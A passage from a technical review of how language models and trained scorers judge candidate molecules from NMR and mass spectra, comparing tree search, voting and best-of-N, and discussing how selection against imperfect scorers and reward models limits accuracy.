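5. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reads all of this, gives each candidate a confidence from 0 to 1 and ranks them.

The peak data are specific to each atom. If a CH2 group in the candidate should appear at 2.7 ppm for hydrogen and 32 ppm for carbon, but the nearest measured peak is at 3.5 and 45 ppm, the group probably sits next to an atom such as oxygen or nitrogen, and that part of the candidate is wrong.

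The table shows how many of 34 molecules came first in the ranking.

| Spectra | Starting guess | Peak matching alone | With DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Right molecule | 29 | 32 |
| Simulated | Wrong isomer | 29 | 29 |
| Simulated, with two false peaks | Right molecule | 17 | 29 |
| Measured | Right molecule | 14 | 23 |
| Measured | Wrong isomer | 7 | 8 |

Priessner and colleagues report that the language model raised accuracy by 26.4%. This is the increase in the fourth row from 41.2% to 67.6%, a gain of 26.4 percentage points, or nine molecules. The gain is statistically significant on the usual test for paired results if re-ranking changed no more than four right answers to wrong ones.

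The baseline was peak matching alone, not a trained scorer like K-MSE's. The starting guess in that row was the right answer, so the test is closer to confirming a suspected structure than to identifying an unknown one. Such confirmation is common in drug research, where chemists usually know what they meant to make. Priessner and colleagues also picked the measured peaks by hand while able to see the correct structures, which removes much of the difficulty of interpreting real spectra.

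When the guess was a wrong isomer, the language model found only one more molecule than peak matching did. It could choose only from the five candidates it received, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that it judged badly.

The 12-molecule gain on spectra with false peaks may also overstate the need for a language model. Priessner and colleagues added the same two peaks to every spectrum, and one was the well-known signal of the solvent DMSO. A simple rule could have deleted that peak before matching.

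### How far to trust the written reasons

In one of the noisy cases, the correct molecule had the largest matching error of the five candidates, at 4.547. DeepSeek-R1 ranked it first because two measured peaks fitted its morpholine ring, which contains one nitrogen and one oxygen and was absent from the other candidates. It suggested that a single atom might account for the high error. In another case, it rejected the candidate with the lowest error, partly because one atom deviated strongly.

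DeepSeek-R1 discounted a suspected error at one atom in the first case but treated one as evidence against the candidate in the second. It chose correctly both times, and the other evidence may have justified the difference. But Priessner and colleagues selected these two successes as illustrations, and DeepSeek-R1 could use the same flexible reasoning to justify a wrong answer. This happened in their small test on five molecules, where Claude's visual assessments improved the ranking of two but led DeepSeek-R1 to favor a plausible account over a better match with the data for another.

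DeepSeek-R1's confidence was a poor indicator of whether its first choice was right. It averaged 0.92 for correct first choices and 0.87 for incorrect ones, with a lot of overlap. Confidence fell steeply down the list, to a median of about 0.20 for fifth place, so the scores were more useful for ranking a molecule's candidates than for deciding whether a chemist should check the first choice.

Other models gave similar results, including o3-mini and the standard version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't reason at length before answering. This suggests that the supplied evidence mattered more than the choice of language model, at least among models of similar ability.

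### How these tasks differ from self-critique

Both studies had the language model judge candidates from other software, whereas GPT-4o-mini scored its own molecules in K-MSE. The source of an answer can matter a lot. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found that 14 open models corrected planted errors from an outside source but missed the same errors in their own output. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of 37 models, reports that models often favour solutions resembling their own reasoning. A strong judge in Priessner and colleagues' system might therefore do worse on molecules it had proposed itself.

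The AstraZeneca judge also had each candidate's predicted peaks from the forward model, so it didn't have to recall where a CH2 group next to oxygen appears. Such specific information seems to help more than general advice. The expert's page on NMR didn't improve the models' results in NMR-Challenge, but GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o improved considerably when Bran and colleagues added a description of the relevant mechanism to the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already did well, gained less.

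The form of the question may matter as well. Bran and colleagues asked whether a route met a plain-language request, or whether a step made chemical sense. Language models are trained on many discussions of both. To score a SMILES string against a list of shifts, the model must work out the structure, predict its peaks and compare them with the list, and an error at any stage can make the score wrong.

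Neither chemistry study had a language model judge its own proposals, and the AstraZeneca judge always had the predicted peaks. The results show that larger models can be useful judges when given help such as predicted peaks, but not that they could replace K-MSE's scorer, which has only the molecule and the measured spectra.

### Right answers that models fail to select

Evidence from mathematics suggests that newer models still have difficulty choosing among their own answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had two models answer each of 86 problems from AIME, an American school maths competition, eight times. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but selected a right one on only 36 (41.9%).

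Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini, choosing among its own answers, still recovered 36% of the possible gain from taking eight samples. If that gain is measured from a single attempt, then a single attempt was right about 35% of the time and self-selection added about 7 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43% of its possible gain.

Jain also found that the stronger of the two models left more right answers unselected, and concluded that the problem grows with ability, but two models are too few to establish a trend. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models gain from checking their own work, and found that, with a suitable method, the relative gain rose steadily with the computation used to train the model. The two results are compatible, because a stronger model can gain more from checking itself and still leave more right answers unselected.

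In Jain's tests, an outside verifier helped only if it was at least as capable as the model that wrote the answers. A stronger model from another company raised accuracy by 3.5 points over self-selection, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. On 86 problems, these are differences of three and two problems, which could easily be chance. But *Mind the Gap* also found that the gain from an outside verifier rises with the verifier's ability and falls with that of the model writing the answers.

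### Why a small chemistry scorer can still help

K-MSE seems to break this rule, because its scorer is tiny compared with GPT-4o, yet the whole system more than doubled GPT-4o's accuracy. This is probably because ability at the particular task matters more than general ability. Solving and checking a maths problem require much the same knowledge, so a generally weaker model is usually also a weaker judge. K-MSE's scorer can't write a sentence or propose a molecule, but it was trained specifically to match molecules with spectra, and it did this far better than GPT-4o-mini.

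If this is right, a small scorer should help less as the language model gets better at NMR. K-MSE improved o1 much less than GPT-4o, which fits this because o1 has far more NMR knowledge. However, o1 also had fewer rounds of search.

Skill in the domain can explain the apparent conflict, but the evidence is indirect because nobody has compared K-MSE's scorer with a strong language model on the same molecules. If the explanation holds, a small scorer will lose its advantage once general models are better at interpreting spectra than it is.

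### How the models of 2026 do at NMR

General models still performed unevenly in early 2026 on MolQuest, the benchmark of 530 measured cases. The table covers eight of the 12 models, on the version of the test that supplies all the data at once. The formula column counts only answers that were valid SMILES. Calibration error is the typical gap, in percentage points, between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

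| Model | Exact match (%) | Right formula (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1 | 90.6 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.1 | 85.5 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2 | 71.6 | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.5 | 56.3 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 20.4 | 81.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4 | 23.9 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3 Max | 4.7 | 13.7 | 57.8 |

In the two DeepSeek rows, reasoning before answering raised exact matches from 5.7% to 20.4%, and far more of the valid answers had the right formula. GPT-5.2's formula score is close to those of models that answered without long reasoning, so it may have run with little or no reasoning. That would help explain why it did so much worse on MolQuest than the older o1 did on NMR-Challenge, though MolQuest's molecules are also harder.

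A newer model is therefore not automatically a better judge. Several of these models still made errors that a program could catch by counting atoms.

The calibration figures are the closest MolQuest comes to testing self-judgement. Qwen3 Max was right less than 5% of the time, so its calibration error of 57.8 points can only come from overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated, although both Gemini 3 models solved far more problems. A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that solved half the problems and always stated 50% confidence would have no calibration error, but its confidence scores would be useless for choosing between candidates.

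In the other version of the test, the model requests each measurement and must also judge when it has enough. Han and colleagues found that this raised Qwen3 Max's score to 15.3% but lowered Kimi K2 Thinking's from 20.6% to 11.3%. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 used the fewest rounds and often gave a wrong structure before requesting enough NMR data.

By June 2026, at least one general model had the main skill that GPT-4o-mini lacked. Kamber had Claude Opus 4.7 predict the NMR spectra of 20 recently published compounds and compared its predictions with those of ChemDraw and MestReNova, two programs that chemists commonly use for this. Claude's average error for hydrogen was 0.079 ppm, the lowest of any tool in the test. For carbon it was 1.37 ppm, about the same as MestReNova's 1.48. For coupling constants, Claude's average error was about 0.5 hertz, compared with roughly 2 for the two programs.

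A model this accurate could act as its own forward model. The singlets of ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate are 1.63 ppm apart, about 20 times the model's average error for hydrogen, so it should be able to reject the wrong ester by predicting both spectra, if it compares them properly.

These results call for some caution because Anthropic tested its own model and the 20 compounds came from only four chemical families. In one family, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted shifts of 10 to 13 ppm for a hydrogen on nitrogen, while the measured values were 6.8 to 7.9 ppm. Every tool also predicted slightly low shifts for C=O carbons, so comparing the tools would not reveal that error. Kamber also didn't ask the model to choose between candidate structures.

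Solving also remains hard for larger molecules. In the tests by Espejo Morales and colleagues, the coding agents scored low on drug-like compounds.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The easiest test would be to have a current model score the molecules that GPT-4o-mini proposed in K-MSE, using the same spectra, and recalculate the correlation. A value near the trained scorer's 0.53 would mean that the original failure was mostly due to GPT-4o-mini's limitations. A value near zero would be strong evidence for the sceptics' view. But the test would not show how well the current model judges its own molecules, or whether it can distinguish close isomers.

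A fuller test would use measured spectra of compounds published after the models' training data ends. For each problem, K-MSE's scorer, a forward model and the language model would score the same fixed list of isomers, some proposed by the language model and some by other systems. The language model would score the list both with and without predicted spectra, to show how much its scores depend on them. Comparing its scores for its own molecules with those for other systems' molecules would reveal any bias towards its own work.

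An evaluation should mainly report how often each judge ranks the right molecule first and how well its scores track similarity to that molecule within each problem. A correlation across all problems can be positive even when the judge can't choose between two candidates for the same spectrum. This happens if simple molecules get high scores and also have candidates close to the right answer. Some candidate lists should also leave out the right molecule, because a laboratory needs to know when to reject every candidate.

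AstraZeneca's 34 molecules are too few for this comparison. A set the size of MolQuest would usually be enough to detect a gap of six percentage points between two judges' success rates, if one succeeds and the other fails on about a fifth of the problems.

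## How much of the gain comes from the scorer, the added knowledge and the search

K-MSE gives a language model fragments from its substructure base, a drawing and formula of each proposed molecule, a tree search, and a trained scorer. Its total score on MolPuzzle doesn't show which of these caused the improvement. In experiments that mostly used GPT-4o-mini as the language model, Zhuang and colleagues removed or replaced some of the parts. Researchers at Amazon later changed only the tree search. Two papers on chemistry tool use reach different conclusions about whether a search is worth using.

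### What the fragments add

Zhuang and colleagues gave the fragments to the older methods as well. The table shows exact matches for GPT-4o-mini, with the number of molecules out of 216 in brackets.

| Method | Without fragments | With fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Single step-by-step answer | 3.7% (8) | 11.1% (24) |
| Tree search with self-assigned scores | 6.9% (15) | 10.6% (23) |
| Debate between copies | 7.9% (17) | 13.0% (28) |
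| Self-refinement | 6.9% (15) | 15.7% (34) |
| Voting | 8.3% (18) | 17.1% (37) |
| K-MSE with GPT-4o-mini as judge | – | 13.4% (29) |
| K-MSE | – | 27.3% (59) |

The fragments tripled the number of correct single answers without any extra calls to the language model, and they about doubled the number of correct answers from voting and self-refinement. Showing GPT-4o-mini more than one fragment per puzzle eventually made K-MSE worse, which Zhuang and colleagues attribute to irrelevant fragments.

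Part of the gain comes from the trained scorer, because it also picks the fragments. When Zhuang and colleagues used a text search to pick them instead, the share of retrieved fragments that belong to the molecule fell by an average of 16.9 percentage points. K-MSE's accuracy fell from 27.3% to 15.3%, or 26 fewer correct answers. The scorer presumably picked the fragments for the older methods too, so the right-hand column of the table doesn't show how much the fragments would help without it.

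### Search with a poor judge

With fragments in the prompt, a single answer solved 24 puzzles, and eight rounds of tree search in which the model scored its own answers solved 23. Voting over eight answers solved 37. K-MSE's search solved only 29 when GPT-4o-mini supplied the scores, even though the critic also had the drawings and formulas.

That version found eight fewer molecules than voting, but the difference is significant on the usual paired test only if the search found at most two molecules that voting missed. This is weak evidence that a search guided by a poor judge does harm. However, the search used at least twice as many model calls as voting without finding more molecules.

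Voting probably does better because it uses agreement between independent attempts, which the tree search discards. A molecule that the model reaches in several such attempts is more likely to be right. K-MSE's rewriting prompt requires each new answer to differ from the last, so repetition in the tree is little evidence that an answer is right. If the scores are also uninformative, the program has almost no basis for choosing an answer.

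### Why the contributions don't add up

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the trained scorer as judge roughly doubled the number of molecules solved, from 29 to 59. The effect looks similar when the critic has no drawing or formula. In that setting K-MSE solved 45 molecules, and the older tree search with fragments, which is the nearest equivalent with self-assigned scores, solved 23. This second comparison is looser because the older search also uses different prompts and a different rule for updating values.

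K-MSE's total gain of 51 molecules can't be divided cleanly into shares, because the parts depend on one another. Replacing the scorer as judge reduced the gain by 30 molecules, replacing it as the source of fragments reduced it by 26, and removing the drawing and formula reduced it by 14. These losses add up to 70, more than the whole gain. The scorer can pick the right molecule only if the language model has proposed it, and a good fragment makes that more likely.

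### The missing controls

None of these experiments measures the effect of the tree search alone. To measure it, Zhuang and colleagues would have needed to run best-of-N with their own scorer, and they don't report doing so. The simplest version would use eight answers, each written with the fragment in the prompt. A version with as many calls as K-MSE would use 17.

If best-of-17 solved about 59 puzzles, the critiques and the tree would add nothing. If it solved about 37, as voting did, the critiques and the tree would account for K-MSE's whole lead over voting. Either result is plausible. In mathematics, best-of-N with a trained scorer often matched or beat more elaborate searches when the budget was large.

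A second control would keep the critiques and rewrites but drop the tree. The model would revise its answer eight times in a row, and the scorer would pick the best of the nine versions. This would show whether it matters which answer the model revises next.

K-MSE also lacks a strict formula filter like the one used by Espejo Morales and colleagues, although only 89 of its 216 final answers with GPT-4o-mini (41.2%) had the right formula.

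Filtering out candidates with wrong formulas could change the comparison between the two judges, because part of the scorer's advantage may come from detecting those formulas. A fair test would apply the same filter to both judges' candidates and then compare how well each judge chooses among the remaining isomers.

Judging by the published figures, getting more formulas right explains only part of K-MSE's lead over voting. Voting with fragments got the formula right on 75 puzzles and solved 37 of them, or about half. K-MSE got the formula right on 89. At the same rate it would have solved about 44, but it solved 59. So about 15 of the 22 extra molecules it solved came from finding the right structure more often once the formula was right. The scorer, the critiques and the tree could each have contributed to that improvement.

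### A different tree with the same scorer

*Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (Fang and Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing the tree. Fang and Wang ran K-MSE on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 16 rounds per molecule, then replaced only the rules for growing the tree, keeping the scorer and the fragments.

Fang and Wang argue that standard tree search wastes a small budget, because the bonus for seldom-visited nodes outweighs the differences in score. The worked example of K-MSE's selection step showed the same problem. Their method, ExTS, first stretches the scores:

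φ(r) = (exp(x / T) − 1) / (exp(1 / T) − 1), with x = (r − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

T is 0.3 by default. Suppose a tree holds three answers with scores of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.62. Their values of x are 0, 0.36 and 1, which stretching changes to 0, 0.09 and 1. The gap between the best two answers grows from 0.14 to 0.91, which is large enough to compete with the bonus.

ExTS also decides at each node whether to create another rewrite or work on an existing one. It estimates a new rewrite's value by sampling from the scores already found below that node. An answer in the bottom quarter of the tree can get at most one rewrite.

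The table gives the average exact-match accuracy over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Single step-by-step answer | 79.8 ± 0.2 |
| K-MSE | 89.8 ± 0.4 |
| ExTS | 91.0 ± 0.6 |
| ExTS with the older type of visit bonus | 89.0 ± 1.5 |

With the new rules, ExTS solved two or three more molecules than K-MSE. It did slightly worse than K-MSE with the older type of bonus, so this small gain depends on which bonus is used. Once the scorer and the fragments are in place, the choice of which answer to revise next seems to matter little.

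K-MSE as a whole still helped a strong model. It removed half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors, compared with 18% of o1's. Claude started from a higher score, so o1's limit of two rounds is a more likely explanation for its small gain than being near the ceiling. But 16 rounds take 33 calls if each needs a critique and a rewrite, and Fang and Wang compared the result with one call. They didn't test voting or best-of-N on this task, so some of the ten-point gain may come from having more answers to choose from.

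The shape of the trees also suggests that deep search contributes little. For 124 of the 216 molecules, no search improved on the first answer. For the other 92, K-MSE's branches ended an average of 4.4 steps below the first answer, but the best-scoring answer averaged only about one step below it. Most of the best-scoring answers must therefore have been first answers or early rewrites, though a few could have taken many steps.

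Rewrites of the same answer also tended to get similar scores. The standard deviation of their scores was 9% of the full range, compared with 30% when Fang and Wang used tree search to improve prompts for a question-answering benchmark. Fresh attempts might give the scorer more varied answers than further rewrites do, which is another reason to run the best-of-N comparison.

### Steering the search and choosing the answer

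Acikalin, Wang and colleagues (2026) present *GEMS*, a system that identifies molecules from mass spectra. They measured the gain from better scoring separately for steering the search and for picking the final answer. GEMS considers only candidates with the known formula, so it has a formula filter built in.

1. A trained network called MIST predicts the unknown molecule's fingerprint from its spectrum.
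2. The program takes up to five isomers from the PubChem database whose fingerprints fit the prediction best. For the test, it leaves out the correct molecule.
3. A second trained network proposes small changes to the bonds that keep the formula the same. The program makes up to three changes in a row, keeping the 16 most promising sequences from each starting molecule at every stage.
4. The program ranks all the molecules it has kept by how well they fit the predicted fingerprint, with a bonus for those that it reached from several starting molecules.

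The predicted fingerprint therefore guides both the changes and the final ranking. Acikalin and colleagues replaced it with the true fingerprint in one of these two steps at a time, keeping the same starting molecules. The table gives percentages for two collections of spectra, NPLIB1 (803 spectra) and MassSpecGym (17,556). "Found" means the correct molecule was somewhere in the final list.

| True fingerprint used for | NPLIB1, found | NPLIB1, ranked first | MassSpecGym, found | MassSpecGym, ranked first |
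|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 57.8 | 29.6 | 46.9 | 30.2 |
| Steering only | 72.9 | 33.3 | 56.1 | 33.8 |
| Final ranking only | 57.8 | 56.7 | 46.9 | 45.1 |

Perfect information helped far more in the final ranking than in steering the search. Better steering added the correct molecule to the list for another 15% of the NPLIB1 spectra, but the imperfect ranking then placed most of those molecules below a wrong one.

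Steering still matters. When Acikalin and colleagues replaced the weights of the network that proposes changes with random ones, GEMS ranked the correct molecule first for only 4.6% of the NPLIB1 spectra. A simpler search without that network reached 26.0% by trying every possible single change and keeping the four sequences with the best-fitting fingerprints from each starting molecule. It took about 13 times as long as the full system, so the trained network mainly saved time.

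If K-MSE works like GEMS, most of its scorer's benefit comes from choosing the final answer, as the size of the visit bonus also suggests. But GEMS can keep up to 245 molecules per spectrum, while a K-MSE tree holds nine answers. With so few candidates, the final choice is easier, and getting the right molecule into the tree probably matters more.

### CheMatAgent: two trained critics for tool use

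The value of search has also been questioned in chemistry tool use, where a language model answers questions by calling other programs. For example, the model may have to look up the PubChem identifier of (5-bromo-2-methoxyphenyl)methanol and then use that number to get the molecular weight. It can't guess the identifier, so it has to make the calls in that order and copy the first result into the second.

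In *CheMatAgent*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 137 tools and built ChemToolBench, a benchmark that pairs each question with a reference chain of tool calls. Their system uses one model to choose tools and another to fill in the inputs. Monte Carlo tree search, guided by two reward models, explores possible chains.

The process reward model's training label for each call is 1 if the call agrees with the reference chain and 0 otherwise. The outcome reward model's label for a final answer is a weighted average of a grade from a GPT model and a rule-based score for the chain of calls, so the outcome model learns partly from a language-model judge.

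The process score gives each new node its starting value V. When the search reaches a final answer with outcome score R, the program updates every node on the way to it:

V ← V + (R − V) / N,

where N is the number of visits, including this one. On the first visit N is 1, so V becomes R and the process score disappears. After that, V is the average of the outcome scores. The process model can therefore influence which new nodes the search tries first, but the outcome model determines their value from then on.

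The main test has 200 questions that need several tool calls. Tool F1 measures how well the chosen tools match the reference chain, penalizing missing and extra calls. Return F1 does the same for the values the calls return. The pass rate is the share of final answers that a language model accepts after comparing them with the reference answer.

| Model and method | Tool F1 | Return F1 | Pass rate (%) |
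|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no search | 81.0 | 75.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, search | 84.3 | 75.3 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no search | 84.5 | 76.7 | 57.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, search | 88.0 | 76.0 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, no search | 92.7 | 85.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, search with earlier critics | 90.8 | 86.4 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, search with trained critics | 92.5 | 85.4 | 72.2 |

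Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the trained critics, because the models that choose the tools and fill in the inputs have the same training in both. In the earlier version, the tool-choosing model also scored the steps and GPT-4o scored the answers. The trained critics raised tool F1 by 1.7 points, but return F1 fell by 1.0 point and the pass rate stayed the same.

Wu and colleagues conclude that their trained critics surpass GPT-4o. Their results support this for choosing tools, but for final answers the trained critics only matched GPT-4o. That could still be useful, because the search no longer needs to call GPT-4o. They report this comparison for only one language model. They also changed both critics at once, so the comparison doesn't show which critic improved the choice of tools.

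The commercial models show the effect of the search most clearly, because Wu and colleagues didn't train them. Search raised GPT-4o-mini's pass rate by 4.3 points when GPT-4o scored the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored its own answers, gained almost nothing. These results fit the view that a search needs a better judge than the model itself, but 4.3 points is only about nine questions and could be chance.

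Llama's much larger gain, from 55% to 72%, is harder to attribute to search because the search version also had a separate model for the inputs and extra training data for the model that chose the tools.

### One Policy Is Enough: the same task without search

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the two models, the two critics and the search with a single model. It reasons briefly, calls a tool and reads the result, then repeats these steps until it can answer, for up to 16 turns.

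They first trained the model to imitate the reference chains, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that a program calculates. If the reference chain has G calls, the model makes M calls, and m of them match in both tool and inputs, then

F1 = 2m / (G + M), and reward = 2 × F1 − 1.

Suppose the reference has three calls and the model makes four, two of which match. F1 is 4/7, or 0.57, and the reward is 0.14. The penalty for extra calls is essential. When Dariani and colleagues rewarded the model only for the share of reference calls it made, it averaged 18 calls per question and almost never reached an answer.

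The table compares their results with CheMatAgent's on the same two open models. "Imitation" means training on the reference chains alone.

| Model and method | Tool F1 | Return F1 | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CheMatAgent with trained critics | 90.8 | 81.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, imitation | 93.5 | 87.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, imitation and reinforcement learning | 95.8 | 88.9 | 68.5 |
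| Llama 3.1 8B, CheMatAgent with trained critics | 92.5 | 85.4 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 94.8 | 88.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation and reinforcement learning | 95.9 | 89.7 | 64.0 |

The single model is clearly better than CheMatAgent at choosing tools and getting the right values from them. Its final answers score about the same with Qwen and 8.2 points lower with Llama. With 200 questions, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the two sets of results were independent.

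Dariani and colleagues' own figures suggest that the Llama result comes from a drop during reinforcement learning, though they read it as a clear advantage for search. After imitation alone, Llama was only 2.7 points behind CheMatAgent. Reinforcement learning then improved its calls but lowered its pass rate by 5.5 points. The reward depends only on the calls, so this stage of training had no safeguard for the quality of the final answer. The same training raised Qwen's pass rate, so it doesn't always do harm.

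### Whether the pass rates are comparable

Wu and colleagues write that GPT-4o judged the final answers. Dariani and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with the same grading prompt but describe their calculation as identical, so the code behind CheMatAgent may differ from the description in its paper. If it doesn't, differences of a few points between the two papers' results could come from the grader.

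GPT-4o may also have favoured some versions of CheMatAgent, because it both scored answers during their searches and graded the final ones. A search that selects answers GPT-4o scores highly could get a higher pass rate without being right more often. GPT-4o has the reference answer when it grades, which should limit this effect.

CheMatAgent's figures may not cover exactly the same 200 questions either. A single run on 200 questions can only give pass rates that are multiples of 0.5%, but CheMatAgent's rates with search include 72.20%, 67.32% and 57.06%. Wu and colleagues may have averaged several runs or left some questions out. The tools had also changed by the time of the later tests. Ten of the 55 tools used for these questions rely on live web services, and Dariani and colleagues kept test questions whose reference values may have gone out of date, which would slightly lower their return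 scores.

The instructions and the format for calling tools made a bigger difference than the scorer, the added knowledge or the search. Qwen 2.5 7B, before training on the task, passed 22.5% of the questions in the CheMatAgent set-up and 54.0% in the newer one. A different grader can't explain most of that gap, because tool F1, which doesn't depend on a grader, also rose from 50.6 to 85.6. CheMatAgent's weak results without search may therefore be due more to its prompts than to the lack of a search.

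These results show that a well-trained model can choose tools better than CheMatAgent on this task without using search. They don't show that search is useless, because Dariani and colleagues never added it to their trained model. A direct test would compare that model with and without search, using the same prompts and grader.

Its result might not carry over to structure elucidation, where more depends on the search. The reference chains in ChemToolBench average about three calls, and a badly formed call returns an error message. The single model learned to use these messages to correct its calls, even though the reference chains contain no failed calls to imitate. A wrong molecule produces no error message, so K-MSE has to rely on its critic and scorer to detect it.

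## What happens when search optimises against an imperfect scorer

A search looks for answers with high scores, and some of those are wrong answers that the scorer overrates. More searching finds more correct answers and more of these overrated wrong ones. Whether it helps overall depends on the scorer's errors, the language model's accuracy and the number of candidates.

### A ceiling that sampling can't raise

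Suppose a language model is right 10% of the time, and a scorer passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are right and 900 are wrong. The scorer passes 90 of the right ones and 90 of the wrong ones, so half of the answers it passes are wrong.

Now let the program sample until an answer passes, and return that answer.

| Attempts allowed | Returns a right answer (%) | Returns a wrong answer (%) | Nothing passes (%) |
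|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 82.0 |
| 5 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 37.1 |
| 10 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 13.7 |
| 20 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 1.9 |

Extra attempts help because the program comes back empty-handed less often, but accuracy can never pass 50%. If the model is right with probability p, and the scorer passes a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

share of passing answers that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

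The share doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Raising t to 100% would increase it only from 50% to 53%, while cutting f to 1% would increase it to 91%. With the original scorer, a language model that was right half the time would bring the share to 90%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on programming tasks. The verifier was each task's standard unit tests, which run a program on known inputs. A larger set of hidden tests checked whether the programs that passed were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the standard tests contained no decimals.

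Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. For some of these models, programs that passed the standard tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could raise their accuracy to GPT-4o's level.

The share of wrong answers among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts. The formula doesn't predict this because it assumes that all problems are equally difficult. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time on half the problems and 1% of the time on the rest, with the same scorer as before. About 25% of the accepted answers are wrong after one attempt, and about 49% are wrong after 20. The share rises because the program accepts answers to the easy problems early, and most of the answers it accepts later are wrong answers to hard problems.

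This matters most when a wrong answer is worse than none, as it may be for a chemist who plans the next synthesis around it. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts. For some model families, though, wrong acceptances rose slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

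The counting checks have the same kind of gap as the unit tests. In the Munich exercise, a program that stopped at the first passing molecule would return whichever ester the model proposed first.

Wrongly rejecting a correct answer is also a bigger problem in chemistry than in most programming tasks. A programming task usually has many correct solutions, so if the verifier wrongly rejects one, another may pass. A set of spectra has only one right molecule, and if a deterministic scorer wrongly rejects that molecule, it will do so every time the search proposes it.

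### When the true score starts to fall

K-MSE ranks its candidates instead of passing or failing them, so there is always a top candidate. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the scorer overrates the top one. This is why Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall beyond about 400 solutions per problem.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the decline systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against a small scorer and checked the results with the large one.

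The true score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N, it followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N).

The variable d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. The constant α reflects the early benefit of selection, and β reflects the damage that builds up later. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using tests with N up to 1,000, then confirmed its prediction with N up to 60,000.

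The distance grows very slowly with N, from 1.14 for nine answers to 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000. A K-MSE tree holds only nine answers, so the selection is mild by comparison, though the formula doesn't strictly apply because the answers aren't independent samples.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the scorer's number and the true score to noise, because the top-ranked answer tends to be one the scorer happened to overrate. Under simple assumptions, noise alone makes the true score rise more slowly than the scorer's number suggests, but never makes it fall. They attribute any fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike anything in the scorer's training data. If longer answers were usually better in training, for example, the scorer may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

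K-MSE's scorer learned from purchasable compounds, so strained or otherwise unusual molecules might mislead it in the same way, though this is a guess by analogy. K-MSE has an advantage in that the language model never sees the scores, so it can't learn to write molecules that exploit them, and the search optimises against the scorer only by selecting among the molecules the model writes.

Larger scorers and more training data both improved the true score, but repeating the data did not. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, while one pass over four times as many comparisons was much better. Zhuang and colleagues trained their scorer for 100 passes on 9,000 molecules. Simulating spectra takes little compute, so adding molecules would be easy to try, although a molecule–spectrum scorer may not behave like a reward model for text.

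Gains from more training data may also come slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and scorers of up to 4 billion parameters, and increased the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. A curve based on √(log M), which grows by only 40% over that 500-fold increase, fitted the results well.

### How accurate a scorer must be for tree search

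If a scorer is unreliable, a simple method may use it better than an elaborate one. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, compared three methods:

- re-ranking, which is best-of-N under another name
- iterative correction, which revises the best answer for up to ten rounds
- a Monte Carlo tree search that builds the answer step by step

The tasks were school maths and turning questions into database queries, and the answers came from CodeLlama-13B, an open model.

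The study controlled the scorer's accuracy by taking the true score and inverting it at random with a set probability. Tree search did worse than both other methods when the scorer was at most 80% accurate. At 90%, its results improved sharply and it began to outperform them. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

The next experiments used real scorers. The table gives the percentage of database questions answered correctly on two benchmarks, Spider and Bird. Generating a single answer per question, with no scorer, gave 62.3% on Spider and 16.0% on Bird.

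| Scorer | Spider: re-rank | Spider: correct | Spider: tree | Bird: re-rank | Bird: correct | Bird: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
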